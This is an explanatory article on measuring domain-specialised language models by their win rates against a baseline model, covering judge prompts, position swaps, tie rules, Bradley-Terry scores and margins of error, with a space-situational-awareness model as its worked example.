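# Win rates against a baseline model as a measure of quality in specialised domains

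## What a win rate against a baseline is meant to show

A win rate against a baseline is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a language model's answer to a baseline model's answer to the same question. The judge can be a person or a third language model. The measure developed alongside general-purpose chatbots, but developers now also use it for models trained for a single field, such as medicine, law or engineering. In those fields, they present a high win rate over the original general-purpose model as evidence that the training worked.

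### Domain models

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge, varied body of text, which makes it a generalist. A domain model is a language model adapted to one specialised field. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, sort the methods of adaptation into four groups: fetching outside knowledge when a question arrives, building it into the model by training, adding small trainable modules, and writing better prompts. Most of the models relevant here were adapted by training.

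That training takes two main forms. In continual pretraining the model goes on predicting the next token, but now on large amounts of text from the field. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes this as laying a "knowledge foundation", while fine-tuning determines how well the model can apply it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with reference answers and adjust the model until it gives those answers a higher probability. If X is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the successive tokens of the reference answer, the training minimises

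L = −Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This formula doesn't separate facts from style. The loss falls whenever the model comes closer to the reference text, so a fine-tuned model learns the length, layout and phrasing of its reference answers along with whatever knowledge they contain.

### Why technical answers are hard to score

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer and one way to write it, as on a multiple-choice exam, which needs only an answer key. But engineers also ask for a tracking workflow, a choice between two sensors or a derivation with its assumptions stated, and two good replies to such a request may have almost no sentences in common.

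The older method is to write a reference answer and count the words that a model's answer shares with it. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how much of the answer's wording also occurs in the reference. BLEU-1 looks at single words, and BLEU-4 at phrases of up to four words. ROUGE, a metric from summarisation, also measures how much of the reference's wording occurs in the answer. Shared wording can be a poor guide to correctness. If the reference is "Atmospheric drag lowers the orbit", the wrong answer "Atmospheric drag raises the orbit" shares four of its five words with it, while the correct answer "The satellite sinks because thin air drains its energy" shares only one of its nine.

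Both kinds of error occur in real data. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 11,528 questions from Reddit and scored the answers against people's replies. The models' BLEU-1 scores lay between 21.1% and 22.6%. When the researchers paired each question with the same model's answer to a different question, the average was still 16.6%. An answer on the wrong topic could therefore earn about three quarters of the score, and the five models' scores were too close to rank them. That proportion may not hold for engineering, because these were opinion questions with many replies to match, which raises the score an unrelated answer can get. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which human evaluators gave a ChatGPT translation of the Greek physician Galen a near-perfect 95.7 but its BLEU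 score was 9.1%.

A language model can match physicians' judgments of answers more closely than word-overlap metrics do. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, the correlation with physicians' marks was 0.361 for BLEU, 0.325 for ROUGE-L, and 0.758 for GPT-4, which was given a reference answer. GPT-4 graded single answers, so the result supports the use of model judges in general rather than pairwise comparison in particular.

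### Comparing two answers instead

A pairwise comparison is one judgement of which of two answers to the same question is better, or that they tie. It needs no reference answer. The baseline model is the fixed opponent in all the comparisons, and the judge is whoever decides them: a model judge or a human judge. With a tie counted, as is usual, as half a win,

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons.

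A win rate of 50% means the model and the baseline are at parity. The win rate measures how often the judge preferred the model's answers, not by how much, so a model whose answers are slightly better every time scores 100%. A win rate of 82% does not mean that 82% of the answers were correct.

The method in its present form dates from March 2023, when a Stanford team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions. For Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the five student authors compared their model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred their own model in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 in 89. Later that month, another academic team used GPT-4 as the judge instead. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a test of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, on which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and Alpaca more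 than 90% of the time.

The Vicuna post is better known for another number, "90% of ChatGPT quality", which was a ratio of total marks rather than a win rate. GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten, and Vicuna's marks totalled 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Yet in the same evaluation, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

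In April 2023 the group opened a public voting site, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before learning which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for votes instead of marks because it is hard to hold many different people to one marking scheme and much easier to ask each of them which answer they prefer. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The site doesn't use a baseline model. Each model is compared with many others, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking.

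Public votes take time and money to gather. *AlpacaEval* gives developers quicker results by comparing every model with the same baseline and automating the judging. In its first version, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. GPT-4's own answers won 95.3% of the time, while the small Alpaca model's won 26.5%. A later version used GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The documentation recommends the tool for quick checks during development but advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, partly because automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

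Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, kept the same design but made the questions harder. Their benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 prompts filtered from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Arena, and it ranks models by their win rates against a single version of GPT-4. They acknowledge that judging answers to such questions takes expert knowledge, but say they used a model judge because experts are slow and expensive.

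### The baseline as a "before" picture

On a leaderboard, the baseline is a shared reference for comparing models, and beating it matters little in itself. In papers on domain models, the baseline is usually the general model that the domain model was trained from, and the win rate is meant to measure what that training added.

*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (November 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their own untuned parents and with larger untuned models. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won 81 of 100 comparisons with an untuned 9-billion model. A fine-tuned 9-billion model won 53 of 100 against an untuned 27-billion model, which is not reliably different from a draw. The paper treats the comparison between each model and its own parent as the clearest estimate of what fine-tuning did, which is sensible because a difference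 in size would otherwise affect the result.

The running example is a study of SSA-LLM-8B, a model for space situational awareness. This is the work of detecting and tracking objects in orbit, predicting where they will go, and deciding which are a threat and what to do about them. Linghu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the model in March 2026 in *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs*. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general model with about 8 billion parameters.

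The team put most of its effort into the training data. It gathered public technical literature on space missions and used a language model, QWQ-Plus, to write questions from it, with worked reasoning and answers. The nine types of question range from telling two concepts apart to evaluating a whole system, and include deriving formulas and calculating parameters. They follow Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental tasks from remembering up to creating. Another model, Qwen-Max, scored the answers so that the team could discard weak ones. QWQ-Plus answered each question 16 times, so the resulting set of about 230,000 samples contains far fewer distinct questions. The team added 600,000 general samples so that the model would keep its other abilities.

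For the test, they ran the same pipeline on different source documents and removed any question too similar to one in the training set, which left 1,644 questions. SSA-LLM-8B and the original Qwen3-8B answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-Max judged only the final answers and was instructed to prefer the one that was better in professionalism, completeness and usability. The filter, the baseline, the judge and the model that wrote the training answers all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

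| | Without visible reasoning | With visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of SSA-LLM-8B over Qwen3-8B | 82.21% | 73.54% |
| BLEU-1 score of Qwen3-8B | 21.33% | 20.75% |
| BLEU-1 score of SSA-LLM-8B | 52.08% | 57.23% |

The domain model wins on both measures, but reasoning affects them differently. When both models reason first, the domain model's win rate drops by almost nine points, while its lead in BLEU-1 grows from about 31 points to 36. Linghu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets the baseline organise its general knowledge and so narrow the gap. The BLEU lead could reflect phrasing, since the reference answers came from the same pipeline as the training answers, and a model that had learned only the pipeline's phrasing would also have gained. The argument for the domain model's quality therefore depends mostly on the win rate.

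Linghu and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the win rate: the knowledge the model gained in fine-tuning gives it a lasting advantage that reasoning at the time of answering cannot fully replace. They also report that, after fine-tuning, the model's score with reasoning on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, fell from 85.32% to 75.89%, though scores on a standard mathematics test held steady. They leave evaluation by human experts to future work.

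Researchers make similar claims in other fields. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to German medicine. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the adapted model beat the original by 0.66 to 0.33. Against a general model more than three times its size, its win rate rose from 0.09 before adaptation to 0.31 after. Doll and colleagues present this increase as evidence that small specialised models can compete, but they caution that such comparisons capture preference and not accuracy.

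Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* that their Chinese legal model was "unbeaten" by GPT-4o in over 75% of comparisons, with GPT-4-turbo as judge. This figure counts both wins and draws, so the win rate is lower unless there were no draws. They recorded a draw whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's preference.

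### From "wins 82%" to "better at the work"

Linghu and colleagues observed that Qwen3-Max preferred one set of answers to another about four times in five. A space agency would like to know whether SSA-LLM-8B is better at space situational awareness, and inferring that from Qwen3-Max's preferences requires five premises.

1. The number is precise. A fresh set of questions of the same kind, or a second run of the judge, would give nearly the same win rate.

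2. The choice of baseline does not distort it. Qwen3-8B has to be an opponent worth beating, and it has to have answered under conditions that let it do its best. Almost any model will post a high win rate against a weak enough opponent.

3. The questions and the idea of "better" match the domain's work. The 1,644 questions should resemble those that people who track satellites and debris need to answer. Professionalism, completeness and usability should be what those people want from an answer, or at least go along with it.

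4. The judge is not swayed by irrelevant features, such as an answer's length, its headings, its place in the pair or its likeness to the judge's own writing. Fine-tuning can change several of these at the same time as it changes what a model knows.

5. The judge can recognise a better technical answer. If one model gets a collision probability right and the other is out by a factor of ten, Qwen3-Max has to notice, even when the wrong answer is the more fluent of the two.

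None of these premises has to hold perfectly. With a win rate of 82%, a bias worth five points would still leave a clear winner. But the premises can fail separately, and meeting one does not make up for failing another. A judge might ignore length and layout and still miss a wrong sign in a derivation. It might catch every wrong sign, but on questions that no satellite operator would ask. Adding more questions will narrow the margin of error even if the judge is responding to tidy headings rather than sound engineering.

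## How a comparison is run, step by step

An automatic comparison has five steps for each question. Someone puts the question in a test set, both models answer it, a program combines the question and the answers into a prompt for the judge, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and the program reads the verdicts. Suppose one question is "How long does a satellite in a circular orbit 500 km above the Earth take to complete one orbit?"

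Linghu and colleagues tested SSA-LLM-8B on EvalScope, a software platform for evaluating language models. Despite its name, the platform's "arena mode" uses a model judge rather than public voting. The judge's standard instructions come from Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark built from Arena prompts.

### Collecting the questions

EvalScope needs only a text file with one question per line, so whoever writes the file decides what the test covers. The questions can be general or specialist and don't need reference answers, according to EvalScope's guide to the procedure, *Arena Mode*.

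For Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues automated that decision. They began with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt out of seven, with one point each for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, a need for technical accuracy, and real-world application. "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, while a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane got six. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

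This filter changes the win rates as well as the subject matter. When the team compared a stronger model with a weaker one, the stronger model won more often on prompts with more points, so the filtered questions will tend to show a wider gap between two models than everything visitors type would.

The worked example in EvalScope's guide shows a similar pattern. A 72-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 83.8% against a 7-billion-parameter one on ten open questions, such as how to manage time better. On twelve factual questions, such as the capital of France, its win rate was 54.7%. The samples are tiny, but the win rate was probably lower on the factual questions because both models could answer them correctly, which gave the judge little reason to prefer either. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues more generally that a draw may mean the question was easy, not that the models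 are equally good.

### Generating the answers

Every model then answers every question under the same settings. In EvalScope's example, each model gives one answer of at most 4,096 tokens, at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The length limit can affect the verdict, because the judge may have to compare an answer that was cut off with a complete one.

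The user names one of the models as the baseline. EvalScope saves all the answers and runs the comparison from the saved files, so a developer can add another model later without regenerating the old answers.

But saved files may not match. EvalScope's *竞技场模式*, a newer Chinese version of the guide, requires all models to have answered the same questions, with the same filters and the same number of repeats. If an answer is missing, or if the same question number has different text in two files, the software stops with an error before it calls the judge. Otherwise, a model that crashed on the hardest questions could get a win rate based only on the easier ones.

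### What the judge reads

The judge receives instructions, the question, and the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The standard template doesn't include a reference answer, a source document or the models' names. If a model searched a database before answering, the judge doesn't see the record of the search.

EvalScope's *GeneralArena* reproduces the judge's instructions, which match those Li and colleagues wrote for Arena-Hard-Auto. The judge must first write its own answer. It then compares both assistants' answers with its own, and identifies and corrects any mistakes. Next it considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. Helpfulness includes correctness and following instructions, and when a question is ambiguous, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. The judge also considers creativity where the task calls for it, and looks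 for important information that the answers leave out. After explaining its reasoning, it picks one of five verdicts: A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or the two are about the same.

For the satellite question, the judge would work out the orbital period itself before checking the models' figures. This makes it less likely to accept the first plausible number it reads. But its own answer is the only standard it has, so if it miscalculates, it may mark a correct answer wrong.

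Li and colleagues print one complete judgement. A user had asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music with letters and numbers. The judge followed every instruction: it composed its own tune, described the two it had received, and found GPT-4's slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's because its structure was more traditional. It reported no significant mistakes in either. But both tunes are marked as having four beats to the bar, while GPT-4's bars contain two beats and GPT-3.5 Turbo's contain three. The judge missed this error, which anyone who reads music could find by counting, even though the bars in its own tune add up correctly.

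### Judging in both orders

The judge compares the same two answers again in reverse order. Both EvalScope and Arena-Hard-Auto use this position swap because model judges can favour an answer for coming first or second. Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 questions therefore produce 1,000 verdicts for each model.

Suppose the domain model's answer to the satellite question is in place A the first time and place B the second. If the judge picks A and then B, the domain model has won twice. If the judge picks A both times, it has chosen by place, and the domain model has one win and one loss, which together count the same as a draw. The swap stops the judge's bias from helping one model more than the other, although the judge is still just as biased.

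Finally, the program finds the verdict in the judge's text and records it. EvalScope's guide describes the result as a win, a draw or a loss. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, explains that the benchmark's five verdicts allow a heavy loss to lower a model's score more than a narrow one.

Linghu and colleagues describe a somewhat different judge, which chose A, B or a tie, gave a reason for each verdict, and assessed answers on professionalism, completeness and usability. The team may have written their own instructions, which EvalScope allows, or they may have been loosely summarising the standard ones. The difference matters because the standard instructions count wordiness against an answer, while a judge assessing completeness may well reward it.

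### Two sets of criteria, two winners

Here are two possible answers to the satellite question. The first is short:

> About 95 minutes.

The second shows the working:

> The orbit's radius is a = 6,378 + 500 = 6,878 km. With μ = 398,600 km³/s² for the Earth, the period is T = 2π√(a³/μ) ≈ 5,677 seconds, or 94.6 minutes. This treats the Earth as a perfect sphere and ignores air drag, which slowly shortens the period.

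Both answers are correct, and which one a judge should prefer depends on the criteria. A judge applying correctness, relevance and concision should prefer the first, since the question was only how long an orbit takes. If the criteria are professionalism, completeness and usability, the judge should prefer the second because it states its assumptions and gives a formula the reader can reuse at other altitudes.

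Fine-tuning a domain model on worked solutions trains it to write answers like the second one. The fine-tuned model could then beat its parent on this question under one set of criteria and lose under the other, even if the parent could already produce the formula.

Judges can apply the same written criteria differently. When LMSYS gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus the same instructions, they sometimes differed on what made a good answer. On a coding question, Claude 3 Opus might choose the simple program that taught the user most, while GPT-4 Turbo might choose the most practical one.

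### A human vote on Arena

On Arena, the person who asks the question also judges the two anonymous answers. After each vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026.

Chiang and colleagues explained in 2024 that a visitor who can't choose after one exchange can keep talking to the same two models until one does better, or can press "tie" or "both are bad". EvalScope's instructions give the judge five verdicts but no equivalent of "both are bad", so the judge can only call two equally wrong answers a tie.

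Votes count towards the rankings only if visitors cast them while the models are anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model's reply can reveal its identity by including its name or its maker's, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations in which that happened.

The visitor gets no list of criteria. Someone who asks about the satellite's orbit may want a number for a school quiz or a formula for a spreadsheet, and votes accordingly. This helps if the aim is to learn what visitors want, because the person who needs the answer decides whether it meets that need. It helps less in a technical field, where a person may ask a question because they couldn't work out the answer.

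### How the two designs differ

A developer who runs an automatic comparison chooses the questions and can make all of them about satellites, whereas Arena uses whatever questions its visitors type. The developer also chooses the judge and can tell it what to value. Arena's judges are members of the public, from students to professional developers, and each has their own idea of a good answer.

Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena also differ in the opponents a model faces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a release of the benchmark's results, covers 72 models that all faced the same version of GPT-4 on the same 500 questions. On Arena, a model faces many opponents. Under the site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model normally has the same chance of selection, with some adjustments, and needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. A plain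 win rate from those votes would depend on which opponents a model drew, so the site calculates scores that allow for this.

An automatic comparison is much easier to repeat. Anyone with the questions, the saved answers and access to the same judge can run it again, and the result should barely change. When LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same model three times at a temperature of zero, the win rates were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%.

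Nobody can repeat an Arena vote in this way. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a collection of votes on 128,287 prompts, hardly any prompt recurs with a different pair of models. Arena considers this a strength because about 70% of each month's prompts are new and developers can't prepare for them. Outsiders can still check how the rankings are calculated, because the site publishes its ranking code and some of its votes.

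Some evaluations combine the two designs. NVIDIA describes an in-house arena in which annotators see a driving clip, a question about it and two anonymous answers, and choose from five degrees of preference. They can also mark both answers as bad or skip the pair. Arena, by contrast, has trained a model on millions of its votes to predict what people will prefer, and this model scores each answer separately.

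### What a report has to state

A win rate is hard to interpret unless the report describes how the comparison was set up. Nine setup choices matter most, and the published description of the SSA-LLM-8B test covers about half of them.

| Choice | What readers need to know | Description of the SSA-LLM-8B test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | The exact model, with its date or size | Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning |
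| System prompts | Any standing instructions to either model | No information |
| Retrieval | Whether either model could look things up | Mentioned for building the data, not for the test |
| Reasoning mode | Whether the models reasoned first, and whether the judge saw it | Both modes, with only final answers compared |
| Answer length limit | The maximum, and whether any answers reached it | No information |
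| Judge version | The exact model, or who the people were | Qwen3-Max, with no date |
| Criteria | The full instructions to the judge | Professionalism, completeness and usability |
| Order handling | One order, random order or both | No information, though EvalScope normally uses both |
| Tie rule | What counts as a tie and how much it is worth | Ties allowed, with no rule for counting them |

The baseline's version date matters because companies release different models under the same name. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 37.9% against the March 2023 version. If a developer reported beating "GPT-4" without giving the date, readers wouldn't know which of these two quite different models was the baseline.

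The system prompt can affect a win rate just as much. LMSYS added one sentence to GPT-3.5 Turbo's system prompt, telling it to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its win rate rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose the system prompts for their own models, so votes there may partly reflect the prompt.

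Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some models. Yi-34B-Chat looked far weaker than the baseline when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, with a win rate of 23.1%, but nearly as good when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, with a win rate of 46.6%.

The rule for scoring ties and bad pairs can change the win rate by more than ten points. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, a model wins 50 and loses 20, the judge calls 10 ties, and both answers are bad in the remaining 20. The win rate is 65% if ties and bad pairs each count as half a win. Stanford AIMS Lab instead scores a bad pair as zero, the same as a loss, which would give 55%. Leaving out both ties and bad pairs would give 71%.

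## From verdicts to a win rate and its margin of error

Judging produces a list of wins, losses and ties. Developers use several simple formulas to turn that list into a win rate, and these can give quite different results for the same verdicts. The margin of error can vary even more, because it depends on what the program counts as a separate piece of evidence.

### Ties

A tie usually counts as half a win. Other evaluations leave ties out and divide the wins by the wins plus the losses, as does *Model Rankings*, a live leaderboard from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60% if ties count as half a win and 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) if they are left out.

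The two rules always agree on which model is ahead. How much they differ on the size of the lead depends on t, the share of comparisons that are ties:

(win rate with ties) − 50% = (1 − t) × [(win rate without ties) − 50%].

Counting each tie as half a win therefore pulls every win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the verdicts on SSA-LLM-8B were ties, it won 72.2% of comparisons outright, and leaving out the ties would raise its win rate from 82.21% to 90.3%. Linghu and colleagues don't give the number of ties, but they write that the judge preferred their model in over four out of five comparisons. Under the usual rule, that is true only if ties made up less than about 4% of the verdicts.

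### When one verdict counts as three

Arena-Hard-Auto gives strong verdicts more weight than slight ones. An adapted copy of its scoring script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, adds one row to a table for each slight win, slight loss or tie, and three identical rows for each strong verdict. It skips any verdict it can't read. The win rate is then calculated from the rows, so each strong verdict counts three times.

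Stanford AIMS Lab uses a gentler rule for the same benchmark. Its scale runs in even steps from 0 for a heavy loss to 1 for a heavy win, so a slight win is worth 0.75 and a slight loss 0.25. Suppose a judge gives a model 40 strong wins, 20 slight wins and 40 slight losses:

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict counts once | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Strong verdicts count three times | (120 + 20) ÷ (120 + 20 + 40) | 78% |
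| Even steps from 0 to 1 | (40 + 15 + 10) ÷ 100 | 65% |

There is a reasonable case for weighting, because a plain win rate counts a hopeless answer and a slightly clumsy one as the same loss, and a developer may want to tell them apart. But a weighted win rate is no longer the share of comparisons a model won. It also depends on how readily the judge uses the word "significantly", so two judges who agreed on every winner could produce different weighted win rates.

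The sample output in EvalScope's guide is consistent with counting each strong verdict three times. The 72-billion-parameter model's win rate on the twelve factual questions was 0.5469. Judging each question in both orders gives 24 games. If every game were worth one point, with half a point for a tie, the win rate would have to be a multiple of 1/48, and the nearest multiples are 0.5417 and 0.5625. If four strong verdicts counted three times each, the total would be 32 points, and 17.5 out of 32 is 0.5469. The ten open questions fit as well. They give 20 games, and seven strong verdicts would raise the total to 34 points, of which 28.5 gives the reported win rate of 0.8382.

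It isn't clear that this rule applied to SSA-LLM-8B, since Linghu and colleagues mention only three verdicts: A, B or a tie. If it did, the 82.21% win rate is only a rough guide to how often the judge preferred the domain model. Even with no ties, the model could have won anywhere from 61% of comparisons, if all its wins were strong and all its losses slight, to 93%, if all its wins were slight and all its losses strong.

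### Bradley-Terry scores and the Elo scale

Arena's scores, which allow for the opponents each model happened to face, come from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a single score, ξ, and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The log-odds of a win are then ξ_A − ξ_B. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the program has to fix one score, and Chiang and colleagues set the first model's to zero.

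The Elo scale, which comes from chess, writes the same scores in larger units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so

lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of winning. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

With only two models, the fitted score adds nothing to the win rate. If the domain model has W wins and L losses against its baseline, and p is its probability of winning a comparison, the probability of that record is proportional to p^W × (1 − p)^L, which is largest when p = W ÷ (W + L). The fitted probability is therefore the win rate, and the score expresses it on a different scale. SSA-LLM-8B's win rate of 82.21% converts to a lead of about 266 Elo points, and its 73.54% with reasoning converts to about 178.

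The scores become useful when there are more models, because they can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has run. In EvalScope's example, the 72-billion-parameter model had an overall win rate of 69.3% against the baseline, and a half-billion-parameter model had 4.7%. The software never compared those two directly. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the larger model's odds of beating the baseline by the baseline's odds of beating the smaller model, and predicts that the larger would beat the smaller 97.9% of the time. That prediction assumes one score per model is enough to describe every match-up, which isn't always true of language models.

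Elo's original method instead updated both players' ratings after each game, changing them more when the result was more surprising. Suppose two models start at 1,000, and a rating can move by at most 32 points per game. If the first model wins and then loses, it finishes on 998.5. If it loses and then wins, it finishes on 1,001.5, even though each model has one win in both cases. Giving later games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their present strength, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes.

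Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show that a maximum-likelihood fit removes this instability, because it uses all the votes at once, regardless of order. They also add a term for each annotator's ability, so that careless annotators have less influence. Arena had already moved from Elo updates to Bradley-Terry scores, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. Some tools still use the old name, however. The function in the Hugging Face script that calculates "Elo" scores actually fits a Bradley-Terry model, and EvalScope lists its method of combining verdicts as "elo".

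### Standard error and the bootstrap

If Linghu and colleagues had drawn a different 1,644 questions from the same pipeline, the win rate would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a win rate p on n independent questions, each a clean win or loss,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate. If the team repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the win rate they would get from an unlimited supply of such questions.

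Because n is under a square root, halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. For a win rate near 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points with 100 questions, 4.9 with 400 and 2.4 with 1,644. Ties narrow the margin because a score of one half is never far from the average. Replacing p × (1 − p) with the variance of the questions' actual scores accounts for ties.

The bootstrap reaches an interval by simulation instead of a formula. For a test of 1,644 questions it goes like this:

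1. Draw 1,644 questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the win rate on this new set.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

This is convenient when the score comes from a complicated procedure, since the program can run the procedure again on each new set. The Hugging Face script does so only 100 times, so chance can noticeably shift each end of the interval.

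Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors, which come from a formula and remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only roughly right. They chose the sandwich errors because they gave smaller intervals when there were many votes. Arena's current ranking software also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the software, reports that this and other changes made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

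### Why the question is the unit

Both methods need independent pieces of evidence, and the two verdicts from a position swap are not independent because the judge reads the same question and the same two answers each time. If the domain model got a formula wrong, it will probably lose in both orders, and the second loss adds little information.

The correlation between the two verdicts, ρ, determines how much the second one helps. Averaging them multiplies the margin of error by √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2), so the margin falls by 29% if the verdicts are uncorrelated and not at all if they always agree. A program can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the two verdicts into one score per question and treating each question as one observation. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole questions, keeping both verdicts together.

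The Hugging Face script draws rows instead, so it treats the two orders, and the three copies of a strong verdict, as separate evidence. The copies exist only to give that verdict more weight and contain no new information. If the script made a hundred copies of every row, the win rate would stay the same but the interval would shrink to a tenth of its width.

EvalScope's sample output suggests that it draws rows too. The interval for the twelve factual questions runs from 0.3906 to 0.6875, which is 12.5/32 to 22/32. Both ends have a denominator of 32, as they would if the software drew 32 rows each time. If it drew whole questions instead, the number of rows would usually change with the number of strong verdicts among them.

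Repeated answers can cause the same problem. If a developer has each model answer every question several times, EvalScope keeps the repeats as separate samples. Ten answers to one question about orbital drag would then look like ten questions, although they all test the same knowledge.

Even different questions may be related. The pipeline behind SSA-LLM-8B has nine question templates and builds its questions around passages from technical documents. Linghu and colleagues don't report how many test questions came from each passage. If each passage produced nine, the 1,644 questions would cover only about 183 passages, and a model that understood a passage would tend to do well on all nine of its questions. Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same passage would make the margin of error about a third wider than the simple formula gives.

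### The interval around 82.21%

Linghu and colleagues report 95% intervals of 81.50% to 82.91% without reasoning and 72.84% to 74.44% with it, but don't explain how they calculated them. The table compares their margins with those the standard formula gives for clean wins and losses, under different assumptions about what counts as independent.

| Treated as independent | Sample size | Margin for 82.21% | Margin for 73.54% |
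|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | 1,644 | ±1.85 points | ±2.13 points |
| Each verdict, with two orders per question | 3,288 | ±1.31 points | ±1.51 points |
| Each row, with every verdict counted three times | 9,864 | ±0.75 points | ±0.87 points |
| Reported by Linghu and colleagues | – | −0.71 / +0.70 points | −0.70 / +0.90 points |

The reported margins are less than half the size they should be if each question is treated as one unit and there were no ties. They are close to what the row-by-row bootstrap would give if the judge had labelled nearly every win and loss significant. With only 100 bootstrap rounds, chance could easily move each end of an interval by a tenth of a point, which would also explain why the second interval is lopsided.

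This is an inference from the numbers, and other explanations are possible. Fewer strong verdicts would widen the row-by-row interval and ties would narrow it, so several mixtures of verdicts could give a margin of about 0.7 points. The team might have mistakenly reported one standard error instead of 1.96. On 3,288 verdicts, one standard error is 0.67 points for the first win rate and 0.77 for the second, which fits about as well.

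Ties are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the questions were ties, the correct margin for 82.21% would be 1.50 points. With one unweighted verdict per question, the lowest possible margin is 1.16 points, and only if the domain model never lost. Averaging two verdicts could lower it further, but only if the model followed the odd pattern of winning most questions in one order and tying them in the other.

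The main result holds even with the wider interval. A win rate of 82.21% is 32 points above 50%, or about 34 standard errors, so SSA-LLM-8B would almost certainly beat Qwen3-8B again on new questions from the same pipeline with the same judge. The drop of 8.67 points when both models reason first is also much larger than its margin of error. That margin is about 2.8 points if the two tests are treated as separate samples, and the true margin is probably smaller because both tests used the same questions.

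Linghu and colleagues also argue that the narrow intervals confirm that the advantage is robust and doesn't come from a small subset of questions. An interval's width can't show this, because on a large enough test the interval could be narrow even if the model's whole lead came from one type of question. Separate win rates for the nine question types would show where the lead comes from. With about 180 questions per type, each would have a margin of error of roughly six points.

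Margins of error that are too narrow are more misleading when the result is close. Suppose a model wins 56 of 100 comparisons with its baseline. The correct interval is about 46% to 66%, so the two models might well be equal. If a program judges each comparison three times in each order and treats all 600 verdicts as independent, the interval shrinks to 52% to 60%, and the developer reports a significant improvement that the data don't support.

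### How few verdicts can change a ranking

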